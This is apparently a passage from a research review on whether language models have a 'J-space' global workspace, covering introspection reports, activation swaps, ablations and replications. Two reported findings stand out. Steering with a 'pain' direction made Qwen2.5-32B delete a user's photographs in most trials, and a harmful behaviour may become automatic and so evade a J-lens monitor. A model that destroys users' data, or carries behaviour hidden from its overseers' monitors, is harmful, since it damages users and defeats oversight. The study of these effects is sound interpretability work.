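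Missing reports are the hardest to interpret, because a model may have the information without reporting it. Zou and colleagues found two relevant groups of attention heads, the components that copy information between positions. One group affects whether a model reports an injection, and the other helps select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the models more often answered "none", even though the second group still carried information about the position.

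Training can make models reluctant to report their internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that models learn to deny having thoughts, and describes an experiment that removed from Gemma 3 27B the internal direction that drives refusals. Detection of injections rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. A change in the response criterion, like the one Phillips proposes for blindsight, would be enough to explain this. With a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.8, a strict criterion gives 11% detections and about 0.1% false alarms, and a looser one gives 64% and 7%. The original Gemma may therefore have had just as much information about the injections as the altered one.

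Encouragement in the prompt doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a document about introspection helped Qwen-32B detect injections but cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

Other models seem unable to report information that is present in their internal activity. In Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters did no better than chance at saying whether someone had altered their processing. Yet in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, a linear probe detected them from internal activity with 75% and 96% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer but expressed less confidence in it when there had been a change, which a tester who recorded only the answers would have missed.

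A state can also affect what a model does without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara used a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. This doesn't show that a model feels anything when the direction is active. Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. But when Ferrara added the pain direction during ordinary tasks and then asked the model what had changed, it didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly.

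"Pain" may be the wrong name for what the direction does. When Ferrara steered models and had them complete texts ending in "I feel:", they wrote words like "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. A wrong name doesn't explain the missing reports, however, because the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B always answered that nothing had changed. Two smaller models learned to report the state perfectly after training on 80 tasks, so they contained the information needed to report it. But the training may have created their ability to use that information in reports, in which case they didn't have access to it for reporting beforehand.

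## Does the same information take different paths in different tasks?

A model's reports can leave out information that affects what it does, as with the direction for pain that changed Qwen's choices. This may be because the model sends the same information along different paths in different tasks, and only some of those paths lead to its reports. Researchers can test this by keeping the input the same, changing the task, and checking whether the same intervention changes the answer in each task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues did this with the language of a passage and the length of a line.

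### Four kinds of task with one passage

The first experiment used eight short passages. The language of each was obvious from the text, but the text never named it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. (For this last task, the researchers had inserted a sentence in another language.) They then used the J-lens to swap the language for another one across the tokens of the question. These are the results for a passage in Spanish, which they swapped for French:

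| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |

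Claude did all four kinds of task correctly without the swap. The swap changed the language Claude named and the answers that depended on the language on essentially every trial across the eight passages. It hardly changed the continuations or the answers about a switch.

The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four kinds of task. So while Claude was continuing the passage, it had the kind of representation of "Spanish" that it uses to name the language, but it apparently didn't need this representation to write Spanish. In Lepori and colleagues' terms, the representation was deployable for naming the language and inert for continuing the passage.

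This is a problem for inferring access from competence. Someone who saw only Claude's fluent Spanish and concluded that it could name the language would have been right, but for a bad reason, because a model without the representation that Claude used for naming might have written equally good Spanish.

Eight passages is a small sample, but chance can't easily explain the contrast. If the swap had changed eight of the sixteen answers at random, the probability that it would change all eight named languages and none of the continuations would be 1 in 12,870.

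The differences between the tasks are a bigger problem. The answer to "What language is this?" depends on a single fact, so a small change may be enough to alter it. When Claude continues the passage, every Spanish word in the passage and in its own output makes another Spanish word more likely. The continuation might therefore partly use "Spanish" in the J-space and still stay in Spanish after the swap. The swap also covered only the tokens of the question, so Claude may have got the language from the passage itself. In that case the continuation did take a different path, but one that could still have involved the J-space at earlier positions.

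The language experiment separates continuing the passage from naming its language in only one direction. The evidence would be stronger if another intervention had the opposite effect, making Claude continue the passage in French but still name the language as Spanish. Neurologists have evidence in both directions for vision. D.F. could grasp objects whose shapes she couldn't recognise, while R.V. could tell shapes apart but grasped them badly.

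Claude's answer to the question about a switch of languages is weak evidence, because we would expect a "yes" even if the task normally relies on the J-space. The swap turns Spanish into French and French into Spanish. If it reached Claude's representation of the passage, the main text would have seemed French and the inserted sentence Spanish, so there would still have been a switch to detect. If it didn't, Claude could have compared the original sentences.

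### Counting characters

The second experiment avoids one of these problems because the researchers applied the swap at every position. It concerns text whose lines must stay within a fixed width. A language model receives text as tokens of varying length, so its input does not directly show how long the current line is. Claude still breaks lines at about the right point, so it must track their length somehow.

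Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven passages of several lines each. It had to continue the passage, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number written as a word. The swap replaced each number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties. For one of the passages, the results were as follows:

| Task | Normal answer | Numbers in the J-lens readout | Answer after the swap |
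| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the passage | A line break at about the right column | None | The same line break |
| Give the number of characters | 46 | At 20 positions | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the number | F | At more than 20 positions | S |

Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial across the eleven passages. Numbers almost never appeared in the readout when Claude was continuing the text. They appeared fairly often when it had to give the count, and most often when it had to give the first letter, even though that answer contains no number. The count and first-letter answers reliably followed the swap, but the line breaks didn't.

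The swap gave only rough control over the count. An exact replacement would have turned 46 into 66, but Claude answered 65. In the first-letter task, Claude could also be off by several characters and still get the letter right, because every number from 40 to 59 begins with F and every number from 60 to 79 begins with S.

The swap left the line breaks unchanged, as expected, because the J-space held no numbers to replace. The absence of those numbers is the more informative result. The J-lens read counts well from the same passages when Claude had to report them, so it is unlikely that the lens is simply bad at reading counts. Claude probably keeps the length of the line in some other form when it only has to decide where to break it.

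Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, suggests a reason in the same set of commentaries as Dehaene and colleagues. If many circuits produce and read a concept, using the same direction for it is efficient. But if only one circuit produces the information and only one other reads it, the two can use their own format. The length of the current line is a plausible example, because a model rarely needs it except to decide when to break the line.

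The two experiments show two ways Claude can perform a task competently without relying on the J-space. The name of the language was in the J-space when Claude continued the Spanish passage, but it had little or no effect on the task, while the count was absent from the J-space when Claude broke lines.

The researchers also looked for two separate representations of the same property. They gave Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. This raised "python" in the J-lens readout, but hardly changed the output of a Python-code probe from which they had removed the part in the J-space. They found the same pattern with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples for each property.

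By contrast, real examples of these properties moved the probes by three to six standard deviations, sometimes without bringing the name of the property into the J-space. For instance, a sentence in the past tense raised the probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. Claude can therefore represent the tense of a sentence and the word for that tense each without the other. However, a probe shows only that information is decodable, so this experiment doesn't establish what Claude uses the representation detected by the probe for.

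### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

The swaps changed one concept at a time. To find out which abilities depend on the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed its most active contents. At each token position, over a range of layers, they removed the part of the state that lay along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't just stop the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy removal covered different ranges of layers.

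Heavy removal cut accuracy on two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, from almost perfect to almost zero. It changed Claude's predictions of ordinary text much less. Where they did change, the right word depended on something the text implied but didn't state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind the name of a species. In those cases, Claude wrote something fluent that would have suited many other texts equally well.

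The researchers also tested fourteen tasks:

| Effect of removal | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Scores stayed close to normal, even with heavy removal | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Scores fell well below those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, with nothing removed | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
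| Scores fell much less with written reasoning than without it | School mathematics problems, in two versions |

The tasks in the two rows differ in the form of the answer, which makes it harder to conclude that those in the first are automatic and those in the second flexible. In the first row, Claude has to choose an option, give a label or copy a phrase. In the second, it usually has to produce the answer itself. People can often pick out a name from a list when they couldn't have recalled it unaided, and the same might be true of a model with part of its internal state missing.

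Factual questions show the problem most clearly. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, and performance on multiple-choice exam questions held up when the J-space was removed. But performance on trivia questions, which also test factual knowledge, didn't. These results don't contradict Anthropic's claim, since some trivia questions take more than one step, but they suggest that the form of the answer may matter as much as the kind of thinking.

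Difficulty is another possible explanation, since almost any damage tends to affect hard tasks more than easy ones. The researchers compared medium removal with removing random directions on the two-step questions and on ordinary text. For the fourteen tasks, they used Haiku 4.5 as the comparison, which gives an idea of how large the losses were but doesn't show how much Claude would have lost if they had removed something else of the same size.

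The two versions of the mathematics test are easier to compare because they used the same problems. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens readout at successively later layers. Each step needs the result of the one before, so removing the 21 can make all the later results wrong. A model that writes "4 + 17 = 21" can read the 21 from its own text in the next forward pass, so it has less to keep in the J-space.

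That is the researchers' explanation, and it fits the results on two-step questions. Written reasoning could also have helped simply by giving Claude more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

### Avoiding a word and bridging a gap

The avoidance test comes closer to a fair comparison than the fourteen tasks, because Claude reads the same passage, such as the one about croissants and the iron tower, and gives a one-word answer in both conditions. It has to either name what the passage implies or avoid naming it. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 items on which Claude did both reliably, giving the implied word a probability of at least 85% when it was supposed to say it and at most 15% when it was supposed to avoid it.

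They then removed the J-lens direction for the implied word from one of two ranges of layers. Removing it late, between 75% and 92% of the way through the model, made Claude less likely to say the word under either instruction, as one would expect if those layers prepare the output. Removing it early, between 38% and 54% of the way through, hardly affected naming but made Claude about five times as likely to say the word when it was supposed to avoid it. A control change of equal size, which suppressed a different word of the same kind, had a much smaller effect on avoidance.

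The early representation of France therefore matters more when Claude has to avoid the word than when Claude has to say it. General damage doesn't explain this well, because the control was equally large and Claude could still name France. But Claude may have managed this because later layers can work out France again from the croissants and the tower. By then it may be too late to choose another country. A fivefold increase in failures can also be small in absolute terms. If failures rose from 2% to 10%, for example, Claude would still avoid the word 90% of the time.

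Removing the J-space had a similarly selective effect in the version of trace conditioning that Jack Lindsey suggested. Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary results in which removing it made Claude worse at predicting "river" from "violin" when other words separated them, but not when they were next to each other.

Claude can look back across the gap, but the gap makes the task more complicated. When the words are adjacent, Claude only has to repeat what followed "violin" last time, whereas with a gap it has to work out which earlier word matters and ignore the others. It may need the J-space for this extra work rather than for the delay itself.

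### Predicting which tasks need the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues propose that, in general, a task needs the J-space when the model has to pass an intermediate result to whichever process the context calls for, and doesn't need it when the computation is automatic. They say they don't know how widely this rule holds and can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it doesn't depend on the J-space. That would make the rule true by definition, so it would fit any results, including the puzzling ones about trivia. To test the rule properly, someone would have to sort new tasks into automatic and flexible ones before removing the J-space, perhaps by how often the training text contains examples of them.

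The researchers swapped each of the numbers in Sonnet 4.5's calculation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Replacing the intermediate result 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7), while replacing 42 with the same number made it more likely to answer 70 (63 + 7). Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, and swapping the 7 had only a partial one. The model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and then put the result there for the multiplication. It would be hard to say in advance that the first addition is automatic and the second isn't.

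The lack of a reliable rule matters to anyone who wants to use the J-lens to monitor a model. The researchers point out that training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it becomes automatic, and that the behaviour might then leave no trace in the J-space.

These experiments also cover only one family of models, and most used Sonnet 4.5, which is old by late 2026. Nanda reports replicating the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but is most interested in the claim that models store intermediate results in a space of this kind. Nanda also suspects that some of the finer details won't hold for other models. Finding intermediate results stored this way in Qwen would not show that Qwen, like Claude, writes in a language without relying on the representation it uses to name that language.

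### Bringing information in when asked

A model may still have access to information when a task that uses it bypasses the J-space. On Block's definition, information is accessible if it is poised for use, whether or not the system is using it. Claude put no count in the J-space when it broke lines, but when asked, it could give the count and work out the first letter. Anyone who looked only at the J-lens readout during line breaking might have wrongly concluded that Claude couldn't say how long the line was.

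D.F. is different in this respect, because asking her about the angle of the slot didn't help her describe it. Her failure at the other tasks shows her lack of access, which the way she posted the card couldn't have shown.

Other questions also brought information into the J-space. The word "adjective" entered the readout only when the question was about the part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same with other properties of a text, such as its tense, tone, and British or American spelling. When Claude only had to give the next word, the name of the property appeared at few positions or none, but Claude's answers still fit the property every time, as when it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

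In the experiments on these properties, the question came before the passage. This makes the task easier, because Claude can look for the property as it reads. A transformer of this kind passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, so a question that comes afterwards can't change what the model has already computed for the passage. The model has to recover the property from what is there. Asking afterwards would therefore be a better test of whether information that Claude extracted for one purpose is available for another.

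The source of the count that Claude reports is also unclear. Claude might convert the representation it uses for line breaks into a number, or it might count the characters again another way. The researchers haven't identified the mechanism that brings information into the J-space. One could find out by altering the representation behind the line breaks, so that Claude breaks lines too early, and then asking for the length. If the reported number changed to match, the two tasks would share a source. If it stayed correct, Claude would be working out the length separately.

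We can tell whether Claude can say how long a line is without knowing which of these is true, but the difference matters for premise 3, which says that information a system represents for one task is available for others. If Claude counts again to report the length, its success at both tasks doesn't support the premise, because the representation it uses for line breaks may still be unavailable for other tasks.

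According to Gurnee and colleagues, a study by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey found that models represent the names and traits of people or things in one format when the text is currently about them and in another when the text mentioned them earlier. Models could access only the first format when asked explicit questions about those details.

Suppose a story says that Anna is a dentist and then turns to her brother Ben. While the model reads about Ben, it may still represent that Anna is a dentist, and this may affect how it continues the story. If someone asks what Anna does, the model can't use that representation to answer, but it may well answer correctly by looking back to the sentence where Anna was the subject.

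## Do language models have one shared store for general use?

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude changed its answers about the language's name, authors who wrote in the language and the word for "hello", as one would expect if those answers drew on a shared store. That test covered only eight passages and one property, a narrow basis for a general claim, so the researchers tried the same kind of swap on many more concepts and questions.

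### One swap, many questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test with unfinished sentences about France. One left out the capital, another the language most people speak there, and a third the continent. For each sentence, the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for France with the one for China at every token position, over the same middle layers. Claude then filled in China's capital, language and continent.

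They then ran the test on months, animals and number words as well as countries. Each category had four questions and four items, which gives twelve replacements per question and 192 trials in all. Claude's top answer matched the replacement in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials, or 53%.

Almost half of the swaps therefore failed even at double strength. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens direction was only weakly present beforehand. Country names were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, while number words were the most weakly present and swapped poorly. The arithmetic of the swap helps to explain this. If a state contains 3 units of "France" and none of "China", the swap removes the 3 units of "France" and adds 3 of "China". If it contains only 0.3 units of "seven", the swap adds only 0.3 units of the new number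 and leaves anything else that represents seven unchanged.

The number may have been so weakly present because Claude calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, which would count against a single store for everything. Or Claude may keep small numbers in a shared store along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words, in which case only the method is at fault. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Nanda's account of how models recall facts suggests another reason why a swap might fail. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and much else before it reaches the words that determine which fact is needed. If Claude has already looked up the answer in earlier layers, replacing the subject may come too late to change it.

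Swapping an unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant", redirected Claude's answers in 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model. The researchers also tested whether some other representation of the step worked as well. For each unspoken step, they averaged Claude's states over prompts that implied it through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the steps. They split the result into a J-space part, which was made from 25 J-lens vectors and typically carried 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part produced the matching answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space directions for the unspoken step at their normal values, so most of its effect apparently passed through the J-space. This control is more convincing here than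 in the experiment on reports, because the fixed directions were mainly those for the intermediate step, and Claude's answer was a different word.

J-lens directions also affect planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote of "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light", changing the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In another example, a question in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small". Swapping the English words for "big" with those for "long" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long".

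These examples widen the range of tasks, but each one uses a different concept, so they show only that directions of this kind have many uses as a group. The France swaps are better evidence that a single representation has many uses.

### How much the J-space holds

In global workspace theory, the workspace has a limited capacity. To estimate the J-space's capacity, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt Claude's states from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until another one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they reached that point at about 25 vectors. These vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained, so by this measure most of what a state contains lies outside the J-space.

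Dehaene and Naccache point out that twenty-five is a lot compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. They suspect the figure is inflated, since several words may describe one object or scene. An experiment with lists of 80 words supports them. When the words were unrelated, the J-lens readout at any comma contained only about six of the words Claude had read, counting all the middle layers together, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list was in the readout after the first few, including animals Claude hadn't read yet. Claude seems to have been representing the category, not remembering the items. When the list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared from the readout after a single colour.

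The count could also be too low because, as Butlin and his co-authors note, the J-lens misses concepts that have no token of their own. Interference between tasks would be better evidence of a limit than any count. Claude could keep two concepts in mind at once when told to, but struggled with multi-step arithmetic while thinking about something else. Dehaene and Naccache describe this drop in performance as moderate.

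### Wiring and sharp transitions

If many processes read from a shared store, a model's weights should show it. Each layer of a transformer has a block that processes each token position separately. Gurnee and colleagues found that these blocks amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but did not especially amplify the outputs of individual neurons.

This follows partly from the method. The J-lens selects directions that have a large average effect on later output, and a direction is more likely to have one if the next layer amplifies it. Butlin and his colleagues similarly point out that the vectors could all be unusually influential because of how the researchers chose them, even if each has its influence in a different way.

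The researchers also identified the attention heads that most faithfully copy J-lens directions from one position to another, and disabled the top 1%. Claude's reports of injected concepts fell from 54% of trials to 9%, but its top prediction for the next word changed at only 5% of positions. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't reduce the reports, and changed 2% of the predictions. A small group of heads therefore carries much of the information that Claude needs for these reports, but has little effect on its predictions for ordinary text. Butlin and his co-authors find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads' scores are averages, and each head might copy only a fragment of the J-space.

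According to the neural version of the theory, information enters the brain's workspace abruptly, in an event called ignition. A stimulus just strong enough to notice tends to produce either the full response or very little. Gurnee and colleagues tested for something similar in Claude. They completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two country names, then measured how close the state at each layer was to the state for each country alone.

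In the early layers, the state followed the mixture, so a blend of 60% and 40% stayed roughly in between. From about 38% of the way through the model, the state was close to one country or the other and flipped at a threshold. The change occurs at about the depth where J-lens readouts start to make sense, and because this measurement doesn't use the J-lens, it is good evidence that something real happens there. But any process that has to choose between two readings might sharpen the difference like this, so the experiment doesn't show that the chosen country becomes available to many other processes.

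In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) looked for sharp transitions in smaller and older models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2. Rahbar trained a probe at every layer to decode properties such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy from the first layer to the last. The index is the steepness of this curve. It fell from 113 to 12 when Rahbar shuffled the labels, so it responds to real structure in the text. Ordinary transformers averaged 130, while the Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism, averaged 69.

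The figure for Mamba can't be right, because the paper gives the two Mamba models scores of 111 and 79. Averaging the scores of the individual models gives about 149 for the ordinary transformers and 95 for Mamba, a smaller difference in the same direction. The scores are also oddly high. By the paper's formula, a score of 130 means that most of the rise in accuracy happens within about 0.03 of a layer. A model has no states between its layers, so differences between such high scores may come largely from the curve fitting.

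Three of Rahbar's four preregistered predictions failed in their original form, including the one closest to the theory's idea of ignition, that stronger input would produce steeper transitions. Even a perfectly sharp rise in a probe's accuracy would show only when information becomes decodable, not whether anything uses it.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three increasingly strong claims about what these experiments found. They accept the weakest, that some models have a privileged set of representations that the models can report, reason with and put to many uses. They see signs of the second, that these representations form a unified stream, but aren't convinced.

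The J-space's limited capacity is one sign of a shared store, since it suggests that a shared mechanism may control what enters. In Claude's arithmetic, 21 leads to 42 and then 49, so earlier contents affect later ones. But nobody has yet explained how information gets into the J-space, and this example doesn't show that everything in the J-space affects what enters. Butlin and his co-authors expect that if there is a shared store, the J-space only approximates it. For example, the store might have one representation for dogs where the J-lens has separate vectors for "dog", "Dog" and "chien".

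The third claim, that there is a full global workspace, also requires specialised modules that all receive the same information. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules in Claude. Without modules, it isn't obvious what broadcasting to all of them would mean. Butlin and his co-authors still don't object to the term "global workspace", provided readers understand how much of the theory this use of it leaves out.

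Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, and call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They think the J-space meets their criterion of global availability, which is close to Block's notion of access. They are especially struck that it emerged in training without anyone designing it, and suggest this happened because a shared workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible processing, on which brains and language models have both converged.

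They also have reservations. Their first draft said that ignition had not yet been demonstrated. They later added the experiment with blended countries as evidence of an all-or-none transition, but they still don't know whether the limits of the J-space resemble those of the human workspace. Claude lacks the brain's loops within a single pass, and it has no lasting memories of past events because conversations don't change its connections.

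The difference between a set and a stream matters more for flexible use than whether a model has modules like the brain's, because success on a few tasks better predicts success on untried ones if shared mechanisms produce it. The France experiment gives some reason for caution, since a swap that worked well for countries worked poorly for numbers.

### Replication in other models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with publicly available weights. They computed the J-lens from only 25 prompts. Their results were mixed:

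| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping the item the model has thought of | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model to keep something in mind | Moderate success |
| Questions in other languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Similarity of J-lens vectors across layers | Four or five blurred bands of layers |
| Two-step questions about facts | Swapping the step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
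| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda regards the core claims as replicated and suggests that the two failures, on rhyme and arithmetic, may be due to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible. But Nanda found the rhyme and arithmetic results among the most persuasive in Claude, because they are hard to explain unless the model stores an intermediate result and then uses it. The two-step questions might have provided similar evidence in Qwen, but they were probably too easy. The evidence from Qwen therefore supports the J-lens as a way of reading a model more strongly than it supports the existence of a store that the model reasons with.

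Another reason Nanda believes in such a store is that a model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to put the 7 somewhere, and the residual stream is the only channel between layers. This and the efficiency of using one direction for a widely used concept are good reasons to expect some sharing, but they don't establish how much.

The team also found that on ambiguous text, such as a line that could be prose or the start of a poem, Qwen's readout contained Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". Pushing the model's state away from these tokens made the model worse at recognising puns, continuing rhymes and responding to hints about wordplay. If the finding holds up, one internal signal of ambiguity serves several purposes. The finding is preliminary, and the researchers chose the prompts because the tokens were prominent there.

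### Does the method guarantee the result?

Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space by looking for what a model is disposed to say. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel, who studies theories of consciousness, argues that this makes their conclusion nearly empty. If a theory defines being conscious of something as having it available for report, and researchers also use reports to find out what a system is conscious of, then the prediction and the evidence come from the same source. They can never disagree, so no experiment could refute the theory. Hoel calls this strict dependency.

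Hoel thinks the other findings add little, because reportable information would naturally be used in reasoning and generalisation too. Broadcast may only mean that later layers are more likely to use easily reported information, and ignition may only mean that the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous input. Hoel also points out that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what a model is about to say, picks up much of the same structure. In the final layers, the J-space mostly contains the next word, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that they drew the line between these layers and the workspace in a "somewhat post-hoc" way.

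The objection is right about reports, since swapping J-lens vectors was almost certain to change what Claude says it is thinking of. It also applies, to some extent, to the finding that later layers amplify J-lens directions.

This objection is much less convincing about reasoning. The J-lens is calculated by averaging over a thousand ordinary texts, and nothing in the calculation requires the direction for "spider" to affect an answer about legs. Claude could have used that direction only to say the word, and not to work out the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then have made Claude more likely to write "ant" but left the number of legs at 8. A system can report information without being able to reuse it, like the program that can only print "Spanish". The method also didn't guarantee success, since most of the 192 swaps failed at normal strength, and swapping the language didn't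 change the language Claude wrote in.

Hoel's argument is also aimed at theories of consciousness, for which reports are often the main evidence. Access is easier to test because it includes reasoning and the control of action, which researchers can measure without asking for a report.

The J-lens can show that information a model could put into words is also available for other purposes. Because it starts from words, though, it can't find information that is available for reasoning but has no word, and Block considered speech the least important part of access. A model might have a second general store that the J-lens never detects. The drop from 28% to 6% in the experiment with unspoken steps is some evidence against this, but only for concepts that have words.

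Hoel also objects to the claim about layers. In Sonnet 4.5, comparing the J-lens vectors of different layers reveals three fairly distinct blocks, and Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace in the middle one. The Intrinsic Perspective reports that someone else ran a similar analysis on a range of open models and found no sharp division. Hoel argues that if these models can do many of the same tasks, the three blocks can't be necessary for those tasks. Hoel doesn't rely heavily on this analysis, but it fits the blurred bands in Qwen, and Gurnee and colleagues say that the transitions are more gradual in some models. The three blocks are therefore weak evidence for a shared store in language models generally. Their absence isn't strong evidence against one, since many processes could share a direction within each layer even if the layers changed gradually.

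### What happens to a message after it arrives

Researchers can avoid some of these uncertainties by building a workspace into a small system, where they know every route information can take. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, trained simple agents with a workspace of four slots. Measures of access stayed about the same when Phua removed some slots but collapsed when Phua removed all four.

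Removing a workspace shows whether a system depends on it, but not what the system does with its contents. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, devised a test for this. In their main model, one module knows who holds each object and another knows where each person is, and they can communicate only through a workspace. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. Asked where the football is, the model should answer "room". He and Wu then replace the first module's message with one from a different input, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. There are three likely outcomes:

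- If the second module ignores the message, the answer is still "room".
- If the message contains a finished answer that the module merely passes on, the answer is "kitchen".
- If the message says "Bill" and the module looks up where Bill is, the answer is "hospital".

Only the last outcome shows that the module combines the message with its own knowledge. It occurred in 97% of cases across four versions of the model, compared with 0.4% when the message was left unchanged.

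Other models gave different results. Two that differed only in their training data each answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. But one passed on finished answers in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the message with its own knowledge in all 512. In a third design, where one module could read all the facts, the system still gave 2,017 correct answers out of 2,048 with everything the modules received from the workspace switched off. Evidently, a system with a built-in workspace doesn't necessarily use it, and good performance doesn't show how the system uses the workspace if it does.

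Removing a workspace can also make it look less important than it is. In models with a second route between the modules, switching off the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, but replacing the message changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones that combining predicts.

He and Wu didn't test the J-space, but they mention it as a natural next target. In their only test on an existing language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote a name and later had to look it up in a table. Replacing the name's internal representation raised the number of answers that showed combining from 12 to 71 out of 128.

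The France swaps rule out the simplest kind of passing on, because the same vector led to a capital, a language or a continent depending on the question. But the vector for China might contain many things associated with China, and the question might merely select one. A test with facts that hold only in the prompt could rule this out. If Bill is in the hospital in a story, and swapping "Jeff" for "Bill" in the J-space makes Claude answer "hospital", the location can't have come from a vector that researchers computed from other texts.
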